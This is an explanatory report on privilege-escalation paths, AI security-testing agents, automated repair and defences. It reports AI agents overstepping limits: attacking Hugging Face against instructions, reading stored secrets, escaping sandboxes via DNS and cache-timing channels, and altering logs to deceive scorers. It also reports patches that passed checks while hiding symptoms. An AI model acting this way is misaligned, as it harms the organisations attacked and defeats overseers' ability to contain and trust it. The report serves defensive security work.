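Removing one arrow would not be enough, because the paths S→W→B→K→A and S→F→A have no arrow in common. A *minimum cut* is the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no path from the start to the target, and here it contains two arrows. There are other minimum cuts, such as K→A with F→A. If some changes are harder than others, the company can give each arrow a weight based on how hard it is to remove, then look for the cut with the lowest total weight instead of the fewest arrows.

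The cut protects only the chosen target. After the company removes B→K and F→A, an intruder with the staff account can still reach the wiki, the file store and the build server. If the build server produces software for customers, the company should run the same calculation with B as the target.

### Choosing what to close

A simpler method is to rank the arrows by the number of paths that use them. S→F, B→K and K→A are each on two paths, and the other four are on one. An administrator who works down this list, skipping S→F because staff need it, closes B→K and K→A. These are on the same two paths, so the second repair blocks no further paths, and S→F→A stays open.

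*Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) also criticises methods that score weaknesses separately. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions on Windows networks. Its graphs can have hundreds of thousands of items and millions of arrows, and a scan of a large company typically reveals thousands of weaknesses. Ngo also cites a 2025 report that about 70% of users in the networks surveyed had at least one path to the most critical accounts and systems.

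A computer can find a minimum cut quickly, but the calculation doesn't account for which arrows people need for their work. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) treats closing any arrow as burdensome, partly because it may require an audit first. Asking an administrator about every arrow in advance would take too long.

Dunagan and colleagues' system, Heat-ray, proposed up to 900 changes or groups of changes at a time, and used an administrator's acceptances and rejections to estimate which other changes would be acceptable. The changes chosen after a few hours of the administrator's time left 96% fewer machines from which an intruder could reach a large part of the organisation. This result comes from one organisation and is based on paths in a graph, so it doesn't mean 96% fewer break-ins.

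In one of Ngo's methods, the administrator sees one path at a time and chooses an arrow to remove from it. At the invented company, the administrator might first see S→F→A and remove F→A. If they then saw S→W→B→K→A and removed B→K, all the paths would be closed after two choices. If they removed W→B instead, S→F→B→K→A would remain and they would need to make a third choice. Ngo proves that minimising the expected number of choices is computationally intractable in general, so large networks need approximations.

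### What the graph leaves out

A graph of escalation paths can't include a flaw that nobody knows about. Any graph drawn before OpenAI's agents found the vulnerability that gave them control of the package store would have omitted it. A company can partly allow for this by assuming that an intruder already controls an important application, such as the wiki, and checking what the intruder could reach from there.

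A graph can also leave out known weaknesses. Dunagan and colleagues' graph had only four kinds of arrow, which covered logins, group membership and administrator rights. It had no arrow for a password in a shared file, so their method would have missed F→A.

The data also goes out of date. A graph drawn in May would not show that the invented company's reporting program lost its login in June. Rebuilding the graph after each change to access would show the change, provided someone recorded it.

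Some arrows can be used only at certain times. If the backup account logs in to the build server only at night, a snapshot taken at noon may not include B→K. The graph would then show only S→F→A, and removing F→A would appear to solve the problem, even though both longer paths would open again for part of the night.

Ignoring time altogether can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the backup account last logged in to the build server on Monday, and the wiki first received the server's password on Tuesday. A graph of the whole week would show a path from the wiki to the backup account that nobody could have followed. Dunagan and colleagues accepted this error and assumed that logins would repeat, which is safer because an intruder with a foothold can wait for the next login.

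### Audits, scanners, testers and agents

Each way of reviewing a network finds some arrows more easily than others.

| Method | What it finds best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration audit | Excessive rights, even if nobody has ever used them | Flaws in programs, and access that looks normal to someone who doesn't know its purpose |
| Scanner | Known flaws and default settings on large numbers of machines | New flaws, and harmful combinations of valid settings |
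| Human tester | Unusual weaknesses, and ways to extend a foothold | Anything the tester has no time to check |
| AI agent | Leads on many machines at once, and connections between documents | Weaknesses that require a graphical interface |

The university network in Lin and colleagues' comparison already had monthly scans and strict patching rules, but the ten professionals still found 49 different valid weaknesses. Most of these were each found by only one or two people, so a single tester would have missed many.

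The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, ran in two versions. The better one came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, in a ranking that rewarded the severity and technical difficulty of findings. Nine of its 11 reports were valid, whereas eight of the professionals reported nothing false. In one false report, the agent claimed to have logged in with a default password when the server had only redirected the agent to the login page.

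The version that came second cost $59 an hour. The cheaper version cost about $18 an hour, but only 6 of its 11 reports were valid findings. Over the ten hours that counted, the cheaper version cost about $30 per valid finding and the better one about $66. But someone has to check each report. If each check takes an hour at $60, both versions cost about $140 per valid finding.

The agents and the people also missed different things. One professional noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it, whereas ARTEMIS started a separate assistant for each promising lead. But ARTEMIS tended to report a weakness and move on, which is a significant limitation when the aim is to find whole escalation paths. The best professionals were more likely to use a weakness to get further into the network.

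Lin and colleagues then gave the cheaper version hints about four weaknesses that people had found but it had missed. With some of the hints, it found all four. This suggests that an agent could find more weaknesses if a defender gave it the inventory, which an outside intruder would first have to reconstruct. The researchers did not test this directly.

These methods work best together. An audit and a scanner can regularly cover the whole network, an agent can look for connections between their findings, and a human tester can check the most serious paths. No arrow should be added to the graph as a fact until someone has confirmed it.

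### What AI found and repaired in DARPA's challenge

The largest public test of automated repair is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours, without human help, searching real open-source programs for vulnerabilities the organisers had planted and trying to write patches for them.

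According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68% of those planted and 80% of those found). They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 real flaws. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report that the systems found 25 real flaws and patched 12 of them.

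DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that DARPA's best-known cost figure, about $152 per task, is the cost of any successful submission, not only a patch. A submission could also be proof that a flaw existed or a correct judgement of someone else's report. Total spending on computing and models was $359,000, according to the presentation, which works out to about $8,300 for each of the 43 repaired flaws. That figure is too high for a single system, because several teams often repaired the same flaw, but it also leaves out two years of work by the people who built the systems.

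A patch can also pass every automatic check and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 planted flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which produced patches that passed the checks for 53 of them. Two experts read the patches and found that 20 were wrong. Some hid the symptom, for example by putting a fixed limit on an endless loop, and others changed what the program did or introduced a new fault. Claude Code's model usage cost about $120, but the manual checks took a person-week.

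A simpler repair agent did slightly worse, with 26 wrong patches out of 57. The more accurate systems in the final did better, with 16–21% of their patches wrong. They typically tested patches against several examples of the flaw or had a model review them. Two teams' systems submitted far more wrong patches than right ones, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on a few tasks.

Reliability mattered as much as technique. One system stopped after its main scheduling machine ran out of memory, and two others stopped scoring partway through, probably because one large program filled their disks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system using only fairly basic techniques could have finished in the top three if it had kept running.

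The competition tested flaws in program code, not misconfigurations, so its results are little evidence of how well an AI system would close B→K or F→A. Those repairs need no new code, but they can go wrong in a similar way. An agent might remove the backup account's access and confirm that every application still runs, but the company might discover months later that it has no backups.

### Safeguards for authorised testing

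Nie and colleagues conclude that researchers have built agents that can act, but have not yet bounded their authority or made their behaviour auditable. An organisation that uses an agent to test its network therefore has to set limits that don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

The first is a written scope, which should list the systems the agent may touch, the actions it may take and the hours when it may run. Lin and colleagues allowed only 12 listed sections of the university's network and excluded outside suppliers and cloud providers. They also ruled out actions that could stop services, destroy data or lock people out of their accounts. The scope should also specify whether an agent that finds a credential may use it or only report it. The network should enforce as much of the scope as possible, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face despite clear instructions.

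Whenever possible, the agent should work on an isolated copy of the system, with invented customer records and replacement passwords. Before the test, someone should try to reach the internet from inside the copy, because models in Anthropic's misconfigured tests reached real organisations after being told they were offline. A copy may lack the forgotten passwords and nightly logins that create escalation paths in the real network, so some tests have to use live systems, and these need closer supervision.

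A spending limit stops an agent that is repeating itself from running up a large bill. It should cover both model usage and computing. In DARPA's final, each team could spend up to $50,000 on models and $85,000 on computing, and no team used its full allowance. One team set its own model budget incorrectly, so it's sensible to test the limit before relying on it.

Someone also needs to be able to stop the test immediately. At the university, a researcher watched each agent throughout while a member of the IT department monitored the network. They could end the agent's program, shut down the machine it ran on or disconnect that machine from the network. They needed more than one option because ending the program might not stop everything if the agent had started other programs. No agent left the permitted scope, but the study had few runs.

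### Does searching first favour defenders?

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in important software before others could use equally capable models to attack it. Defenders are well placed to do this because they can read their own settings and source code, search without hiding, and repeat the search after every change. Because an intruder needs every step on an escalation path to work, defenders can block the path by closing whichever step they choose.

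However, an intruder needs only one complete path, and finding a weakness doesn't fix it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by May. Anthropic said progress was now limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws. According to *Project Glasswing Update* (2026), some open-source maintainers had asked Anthropic to disclose flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

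Verification removes a substantial share of the findings. The same post reports 6,202 open-source findings provisionally rated high or critical, and Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 of them (about 63%) to keep that rating after checks. Anthropic had disclosed an estimated 530 such flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). Across all severity levels, Anthropic's public record, quoted in Openwall (2026), listed 1,596 disclosed flaws and 97 known patches (6%).

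Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the small number of patches suspicious and criticised Anthropic for not releasing more details. The time needed to patch could explain part of the small number. Anthropic said that a serious flaw took about two weeks on average to patch, and any flaw disclosed within the previous few days would still count as unpatched. The figures are also from May, and Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that Anthropic didn't update its record again until about September. They show that there was a queue of unpatched flaws in May, but not how long it is now.

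Once a patch is written, organisations still have to install it. An official from the US health research agency ARPA-H said at the DARPA final that health care takes 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. A system that writes a patch in 45 minutes does little to shorten a delay that comes from testing the patch, finding the owner or waiting until a hospital can switch off a machine.

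The longer this delay, the less a head start is worth. Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance each day of finding a path the company already knows about. The chance that the intruder finds it before the repair is done is 1% if the repair takes one day, 13% if it takes two weeks, 53% if it takes 75 days, and over 99% if it takes 491 days. If AI doubles the intruder's daily chance, the company has to halve its repair time to keep the risk about the same.

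Defenders therefore gain most from searching first when they can also repair quickly. They often can with misconfigurations, which the company can correct itself. Quick repair is less likely when the flaw is in other people's software, or when a small organisation has nobody to check a long list of findings. Zhang and colleagues note that the systems in DARPA's final cost hundreds of dollars per task and ran on large cloud installations, while small teams need something that runs cheaply on one machine.

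The access graph can help the company protect its most important accounts before it has repaired every weakness. If the wiki had a vulnerability with no patch, for example, the company could remove B→K and F→A the same day. An intruder could still take over the wiki and the build server, but would have no known path to the administrator's account.

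## Which preventive measures close these paths?

To remove the arrow B→K from its network, the invented company has to create a separate backup account for the build server, give it the right permissions and make sure the nightly backups still run. Most preventive measures involve this kind of work, because removing a permission, credential or connection that an intruder would need may also take away something that an employee or program needs.

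After every change, the administrator has to test that the forbidden action now fails and that legitimate work still succeeds. Without the first test, a path that is still open can go unnoticed, because it doesn't disrupt staff and prompt complaints as a broken wiki would.

### Fewer rights and separate administrator accounts

Least privilege makes an account less useful to anyone who takes it over. In the company's graph, the backup account leads to the administrator's account because it can read a saved copy of the login system. The company could split the job so that one account copies the business databases and another copies only the login system. An intruder who captured the database account could still read salaries and customer records, but couldn't use it to take over the whole network. The account that copies the login system would need stronger protection and should never log in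 to the build server.

Administrators need separate accounts for ordinary and privileged work. If an administrator reads email with an ordinary account, a harmful attachment gains only that account's rights. The protection is much weaker if the administrator does privileged work on the same laptop, because the privileged credential is on a machine that opens attachments. Many organisations therefore give administrators a second machine, which costs money and makes small jobs slower. Organisations can check the separation in their login records, which should show no privileged accounts on ordinary workstations.

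An organisation can also remove *standing privileges*, which are rights an account holds all the time. An administrator who needs elevated rights for two hours a week can request them for those hours, and so holds them for about 1% of the week. An intruder who controls the account may still wait for the administrator to activate the rights. The main drawback is delay, especially when a server fails at night and nobody is awake to approve the request. The organisation can keep an emergency account for such cases, with its credential in a safe.

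Administrators can test these measures by logging in as the account and trying something that should fail, such as opening the backup of the login system. This is more reliable than checking a list of permissions, which can miss rights granted through nested groups.

### Individual credentials that expire

A *secrets manager* is a vault that gives credentials to approved programs when they need them, so nobody has to leave a password in a settings file. But the vault needs a way to identify each program. If the backup program identifies itself with a password kept in the shared folder, an attacker who can read the folder can still get the credentials, with one extra step. On a cloud machine or a centrally managed server, the platform can usually confirm the program's identity, which avoids this problem.

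Short-lived credentials also work well against old leaks. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with CISA, NSA and the national cybersecurity centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when a job is complete. An attacker who finds a two-year-old password in a log can't use it if it expired the day it was logged.

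Short-lived credentials work less well against an intruder who is already active. OpenAI's agents took more than 160 recorded actions an hour on average in the Hugging Face campaign, so even a one-hour credential would give them plenty of time. An intruder who controls a program that gets its credentials from a vault can also request a new one whenever the old one expires. In that case, limiting what the credential allows is more important than limiting how long it lasts.

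Giving each program its own credential lets the company withdraw one program's access without stopping the others. The company can test this by withdrawing one credential and confirming that only that program stops working. It should also check that an expired credential stops working on connections that are already open, because some services check credentials only when a connection opens.

The main drawbacks are that programs across the company can't log in if the vault breaks down, and that its administrators can reach every credential inside. The vault therefore needs a tested backup and very few administrators.

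### A check on every request

Restoring the login on the invented company's reporting program would keep out visitors and unknown machines, but any employee could still log in and read the salaries. The program also needs *authorisation*, a check on what each user may do once the login has identified them. The personnel department could then see salaries, while the corridor screen would have its own account that can read only the sales charts.

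The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an intruder can exploit outdated approvals if a system checks permissions only at startup. The support technician who moved to another team, for example, could keep reading the finance folders as long as an old session stayed open.

The central idea of *zero trust* is to check access to each resource, wherever on the network the request comes from. The approach is described in the NIST guide that compared a trusted network to an airport boarding area, and CISA has since added it to its general advice. CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure* (2025) is a voluntary baseline for operators of essential services. Its four new goals include using zero-trust principles to limit lateral movement, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure*.

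A tester can check access controls on internal applications by trying to open each one without a login, as an employee who shouldn't have access, and at its direct address instead of through the company's gateway. The direct address is easy to forget, and an application that relies on its gateway may have no other protection. Most of the cost comes from old applications that can't use the company's normal login. The company can put a gateway in front of them, as long as it also blocks every other route to them.

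### Secure defaults and patches

An earlier edition of CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals (CPGs)* recommends changing default passwords because intruders use them both to get in and to move around once inside. Changing them only on internet-facing equipment addresses only the first use. The same edition recommends that buyers prefer the more secure of two products when cost and function are similar. This saves customers effort, because the manufacturer does security work that each of them would otherwise have to repeat.

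Patching removes a known flaw, but a program may keep running its old code until someone restarts it. Administrators should therefore check the version that is running as well as the version on the disk. Patching also requires testing and restarts, and a patch occasionally breaks something.

Even an organisation that installs every release on the day it appears can still have flaws whose fixes have not been released. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the source code of Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, had contained a fix for one such flaw since February 2026, but nobody knew then that it was a security vulnerability, and no new version came out. OpenAI found the danger months later while testing its own defences.

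### Segmentation and outbound traffic

Network segmentation blocks a path even when the attacker has a valid credential. If sales laptops can't connect to the database server, a junior employee who finds the backup password can't use it from her desk. She would first have to take over a machine that can connect, such as the backup server.

Companies tend to pay more attention to incoming connections than to outgoing ones. A build server may only need to fetch components from the package store. If it can also reach any address on the internet, an intruder who controls it can download tools and send out data. An *allow list* blocks connections to all destinations except those it names.

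Defenders also need to check what each destination on the allow list can reach. Suppose the build server may contact only the package store, but the package store may contact the internet. An intruder on the build server who can make the store forward requests has internet access, even though no rule on the build server permits it. OpenAI calls such indirect routes "transitive" and found that blocking direct internet access had not been enough because of them.

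A tester verifies segmentation by trying to connect from an ordinary workstation to machines that should be out of reach, then from a server to an outside address the company owns. Network diagrams are no substitute for these tests, as NSA and CISA assessors showed when they found forgotten links into industrial networks. Most of the work is upkeep, because suppliers change their addresses, new programs need new connections, and each blocked update leads to a request for an exception that somebody has to remove later.

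### Narrow identities and admission rules for cloud workloads

The invented company can protect its customers' records by giving the invoice program and the picture program separate identities. In a cluster, it also needs to control what new workloads may do. It can do this with an *admission rule*, a check that the cluster applies to every request to start a workload. The rule can reject a request for a container with full control of its host, access to the host's files or an identity reserved for another program.

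OpenAI's report says that agents created a privileged container with access to its host's files in one of the connected clusters at Hugging Face. An admission rule against such containers would have stopped this step, unless the agents' credentials also let them change the rule. The right to start workloads and the right to edit admission rules should therefore belong to different accounts.

An administrator can easily test the rules by submitting a harmless container with a forbidden setting and confirming that the cluster rejects it. Introducing the rules is harder because some legitimate tools, including security tools, need access to the host. The administrator can first run the rules in a mode that only records what they would have rejected, approve the necessary exceptions, and start enforcing the rules after a few weeks. Each exception should name one program, since an exception for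 a whole team can bring the original problem back.

### When two layers are really one

Any of these measures can fail, so organisations combine them. If two controls each have a 10% chance of failing against a particular intruder, and the failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. But if half of each control's 10% comes from the possible theft of one administrator's password, which can switch off both, the chance that both fail is at least 5%. Adding the second control then at most halves the risk.

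OpenAI's package store, which many runs used with one shared credential, let agents get around the barriers separating runs from each other and from the internet.

OpenAI now recommends several overlapping, independent controls for each security objective, and extra protection for the systems that manage those controls. To check that controls are independent, an organisation can list who can change each one, which machine it runs on and which services it needs. Anything that appears in the lists for two controls can defeat both. At the invented company, the same administrator account can change both the firewall in front of the databases and the databases' own permissions, so these two controls are less independent than they appear.

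Defenses can rarely be completely independent, because most companies have only one login system and a small group of administrators. Partial separation is still worthwhile. For example, a company could manage its firewall through an account that exists only on the firewall, so that an intruder who took over the login system would not automatically control the firewall too.

Security controls also weaken over time. OpenAI's report attributes some accidental gaps to several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, which is how the invented company exposed its salaries between March and June. The report recommends using AI agents to test continuously whether a system's most important security rules still hold. An ordinary script would be enough for a simple rule. If a script had tried to read the salary table from a junior employee's account every night, the company would have learned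 of the exposure the morning after the web team removed the login.

### Rules for an organisation's own agents

When the junior employee's agent made the sales table, it worked from her account until it found the backup password. Sharing her account is convenient, but the logs don't show whether she or the agent took an action, and the agent can open everything she can, including her email and personnel file.

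The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving every agent its own identity and keys, and keeping a register of approved agents. Systems should reject any agent that isn't in the register, and someone should regularly compare the register with the agents running. These measures matter most for agents that can start other agents, because a company may otherwise have dozens of agents without an owner.

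The agent's rights should cover one task and end with it. For the sales table, it needs only read access to last year's regional totals, perhaps until the end of the afternoon. Least privilege can also mean adding a right, since that access would have let the agent finish the job within its permissions.

A separate identity can create a new escalation path if the agent has more rights than the people who use it. In one of the agencies' invented scenarios, an agent that installs software updates can write to almost every file on the company's devices. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which the insider has no right to do. Security specialists call such an agent a *confused deputy*, meaning a trusted program that misuses its rights on behalf of someone who doesn't have them. To prevent this, the system has to check both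 the person's rights and the agent's, and permit only actions that both are allowed to take.

Some actions should also require a person's approval. The agencies' examples include resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They say the system's designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decides for itself could classify a risky step as routine. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

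Requiring approval is an effective control only if the agent can't act without it. If the agent already has the administrator's password and is instructed to ask before using it, the company is relying on the agent to ask. A stronger design keeps credentials in a vault until a person has approved the exact action, then releases one that works only for that action and expires.

People can also approve requests too readily. If the company's agents make 40 requests a day and a proper check takes three minutes, the reviewer needs two hours a day and will probably start approving requests without reading them. Narrow rights help because an agent that can't attempt most dangerous actions needs approval less often. OpenAI offers its customers a second model that reviews actions needing higher permissions, then blocks the risky ones or prompts the user. In preliminary tests on records from the Hugging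 Face incident, this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. That would reduce a person's workload, but catching most dangerous actions isn't enough when a missed one could destroy the company's backups.

Finally, an agent's owner has to treat every service the agent can reach as part of the boundary around it. After July, OpenAI cut many of its research environment's connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. When OpenAI had other agents attack the environment, nearly all of these services had flaws that could give the agents some internet access. Owners should list such easily overlooked services alongside the obvious ones, remove those the task doesn't need, and secure the rest as carefully as an internet-facing application.

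Beyond technical limits, the agencies say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals the same advice in August 2026, after an incident involving an agent. The joint guidance relies on invented scenarios and doesn't estimate how much each measure reduces the risk, so it is better evidence of what experts in five governments agree on than of what works best.

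### Why good behaviour can't replace access control

OpenAI's most encouraging result, mentioned earlier, is that its commercial instructions and software could cut attacks outside the task to less than 1% of their original level. If this preliminary result holds, the reduction required only text and software that the company already had.

But the 1% is relative to the original rate of attacks, so the number of attackers left in a large group of agents depends on that rate. Suppose 10% of agents would originally have attacked something outside their task, and the new set-up reduces this to 0.1%. Among 1,200 agents, roughly the number on the July message board, the expected number of attackers falls from 120 to about one. If the agents act independently, the chance of at least one attacker is still about 70%. One attacker may be enough, because agents that share their findings can all use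 the same discovery.

The result is also specific to particular models and instructions. An outsider can hide instructions in a web page or an email that the agent reads, a technique called *prompt injection*. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents may bypass their instructions to reach a goal, or behave differently during an evaluation. A criminal who has stolen the junior employee's password will use a different agent with different instructions. A file permission restricts the agent in the same way in all of these cases.

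Access control cannot stop an agent from misusing the permissions it has been given. An agent that may edit the sales table can enter wrong figures without exceeding any permission. The more rights a task needs, the more the company depends on the agent to use them well. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, accordingly lists model alignment (training a model to act as its developers intend) alongside sandboxing (running a program that might misbehave in an isolated environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring.

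### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the test that had led to the break-in, initially denied all outbound network access to the affected research environment, and required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine. It later removed the package store from that environment.

The longer-term design in OpenAI's August report assumes that an intruder may already control any single program, service or machine. High-risk code has to run in a virtual machine, with separate network restrictions around the virtual machine and the cluster. Further controls are meant to stop a program from changing its own restrictions. OpenAI also reduced standing privileges and removed shared services that might be vulnerable, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

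These measures didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and reached a chatbot outside the company. By then, OpenAI had replaced the live internet with what it calls an offline world, a stored copy of web pages where models can practise browsing. It paused its frontier training and set teams of its own agents to look for other ways out.

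The agents found previously unknown flaws and ways to escape from virtual machines. They also found that they could communicate by changing data in a processor's cache (its small, fast memory) and timing how long the data took to load. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said misconfigurations in its own services were among the weaknesses that let agents move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed what the agents found and resumed training on 1 October.

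OpenAI said its own tests had found no route to the internet that was both trivial to use and possible to hide from its monitors. This doesn't rule out a route that is difficult to use or one that the monitors would notice. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several further vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the patches.

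The September escape is stronger evidence that a single barrier can fail than that the whole approach does. One wrong setting defeated months of careful isolation, but the model gained only limited access, and OpenAI says it contained the incident. According to a statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI now reserves computing power for continuous attacks on its own defences and considers the results when deciding whether training can proceed safely.

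### Old systems, staff time and less useful agents

Administrators are often right to object that these measures will break old systems. An application from 2009 may have one built-in password, no support for individual accounts and a supplier that no longer exists. The company can still put the application in a separate network segment, allow access only through a gateway with a proper login, and block its outbound traffic. These steps don't fix the application's flaws, but they reduce the number of people and programs that can reach them. The company should also name an owner and set a date for replacing the application, because temporary isolation can easily last another ten years.

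Operators of factories and power stations have less freedom to experiment, since a blocked connection may stop a physical process. They have to test changes on spare equipment or wait for planned maintenance. CISA rates its current goals for cost, impact and ease of implementation, but Inside Privacy quotes CISA's warning that these ratings "do not necessarily extend" to industrial control systems.

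Staff time is a more general obstacle. If a company has 300 service accounts and each takes 20 minutes to review, the first review takes one person 100 hours, or about two and a half working weeks. In a letter introducing the updated goals, CISA acknowledges that smaller organisations have adopted them less and often struggle to turn general goals into concrete action. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* counts weak access controls and underfunded maintenance among problems that have persisted for decades, which suggests that more advice alone won't solve them.

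A small company can reduce the work by starting with the accounts on the shortest paths to the administrator in its access graph, and by preferring measures that save time later. Software that changes workstation passwords automatically takes effort to install, but staff no longer have to change them by hand. Removing a forgotten application takes an afternoon, and nobody has to patch it again.

Preventive measures are a noticeable burden even for a rich company. OpenAI said its stricter standards required substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to its research. Help Net Security reports that expanded monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

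Restrictions can also make agents less useful. Models trained on a stored copy of the web may be less prepared for real sites, because the copy can't fully reproduce sites that change or respond unexpectedly. OpenAI says its models don't need the live internet for training or most evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The models still have browsers and other tools offline. OpenAI hasn't said which improvements would justify wider access.

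AI data centres could be isolated more strictly by physically separating them from the internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, said this would require stationing research teams at data centres around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would justify it.

An ordinary company usually loses less, because most office tasks need only a few kinds of data. The agencies recommend starting with little access and extending it as the agent proves reliable. They also suggest considering whether the task needs an agent at all. If the junior employee wants the same sales table every month, a scheduled report would produce it with fixed permissions and fixed steps.

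### Which measure fits which weakness

For each of the seven common faults, the table lists a main preventive measure and a second one that limits the damage if the first fails. The two are independent only if they don't rely on the same credential, service or administrator account.

| Weakness | Main measure | Second layer | Quick check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts with unnecessary rights | Least privilege and separate administrator accounts | Segmentation around the most sensitive systems | Log in as the account and try a forbidden action |
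| Credentials in files, logs and settings | Secrets manager and replacement of exposed credentials | Short lifetimes and narrow rights | Try the old credential and confirm that it fails |
| One credential shared by many programs or machines | An individual credential for each | Segmentation between the programs or machines | Withdraw one credential and see whether only one program stops |
| Administrator jobs that ordinary users can alter | Write access for administrators only | A job account with rights to one task | Try to edit the job's files from an ordinary account |
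| Internal applications with a default password or no login | Secure defaults, login and authorisation | Segmentation that limits who can connect | Open the application without logging in, then as the wrong employee |
| Internal applications with flaws of their own | Patching, or repair by the programmers | Restricted outbound traffic and a low-privilege service account | Compare the running version with the latest fix |
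| Cloud workloads that inherit their host's identity | A narrow identity for each workload | Admission rules and blocked access to the host's identity | Start a harmless test workload and see what it can reach |

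## How is escalation detected and stopped in time?

A nightly script that tries to read the salary table can reveal an open path to it, but not whether anyone is using that path. To catch an intruder, the invented company also has to record what its accounts and machines do, pick out the few events that matter, and give someone the authority to act on them.

### Signals of escalation

An intruder using a valid credential looks like the account's owner, so the useful signs come from what the account does. One of the clearest signs is a new administrator account, because a company creates few of them and can check each one against a written request. On 26 June, OpenAI's agents created two administrator accounts in the package store within ten minutes. According to OpenAI, its responders found evidence of an unauthorised account there nine days later, on 5 July.

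Service accounts are easier to watch than people because they do much the same thing every day, so a login by the backup account from a sales laptop stands out. A refused request also stands out, because a program that has worked for a year seldom starts requesting access it doesn't have.

Unusual access to stored credentials is another sign. The invoice program may need two passwords from the vault, so if its account suddenly reads hundreds, someone else is probably using it. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets.

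Unexpected connections between internal systems are also a useful sign of escalation. The picture program, for example, has no reason to contact the login system. Outgoing connections are harder to judge. At Hugging Face, the agents passed commands and data through ordinary public services, which noze points out have excellent reputations and don't set off alarms for suspicious addresses. Checking whether a particular program has any reason to contact a service is more useful than checking the service's reputation.

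Elastic, which sells security software, recommends keeping alerts for stolen credentials and unusual destinations switched on even when an approved AI agent triggers them. This is sensible because the sales-table agent was also an approved program. After the Hugging Face break-in, Elastic matched its detection rules to the attack and replayed it with mock data. This shows which behaviour the rules cover, but not whether they would have caught the agents in time.

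A *decoy credential* is a password or key that no legitimate program uses, left where an intruder is likely to look. The invented company could put one in the shared folder, in a file that appears to belong to the payroll system. The credential gives no access, but any attempt to use it raises an alert. OpenAI's agents checked whether the Hugging Face credentials they found worked, and an agent that tests credentials in this way would probably try a decoy. An authorised scanner or a curious employee might also trigger the alert, and the decoy won't detect an intruder who never opens the folder.

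Some signs suggest that the intruder is an AI agent. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* lists several from a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, including repeating actions that had already succeeded and following a brilliant move with a pointless command. These signs can help responders judge how fast the intruder will move, though they may disappear as models improve. An unauthorised login needs investigating whether a person or an agent is behind it.

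### Logs the intruder can't change

An intruder with administrator rights on a machine can usually delete its logs or turn off logging. Each machine should therefore send its log entries immediately to a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't let the sender change old ones. That system should have its own administrator accounts. If a busy machine suddenly stops sending entries, that should trigger an alert.

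OpenAI found that the agents in its security test sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, mainly to deceive the automated scorer. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its scorers and monitors used.

The 956 secrets the agents accessed on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them, but such credentials might let an intruder switch sensors off or send false data, depending on the permissions they carry. It is safer to keep them in a separate vault from the one the sensors help protect.

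### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a company records one million events a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector catches 90% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It catches 90 malicious events but also raises about 1,000 false alerts (0.1% of the other 999,900 events), so only about 8% of its 1,090 alerts are real. This is the *base-rate problem*. When harmless events far outnumber malicious ones, even a small error rate produces mostly false alerts.

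One solution is to require a second signal before raising an alert. The table assumes that the second signal also catches 90% of malicious events, wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and is independent of the first.

| Rule for raising an alert | Malicious events caught | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal alone | 90 | About 1,000 | 8% |
| Both signals | 81 | About 10 | 89% |
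| Either signal | 99 | About 11,000 | 1% |

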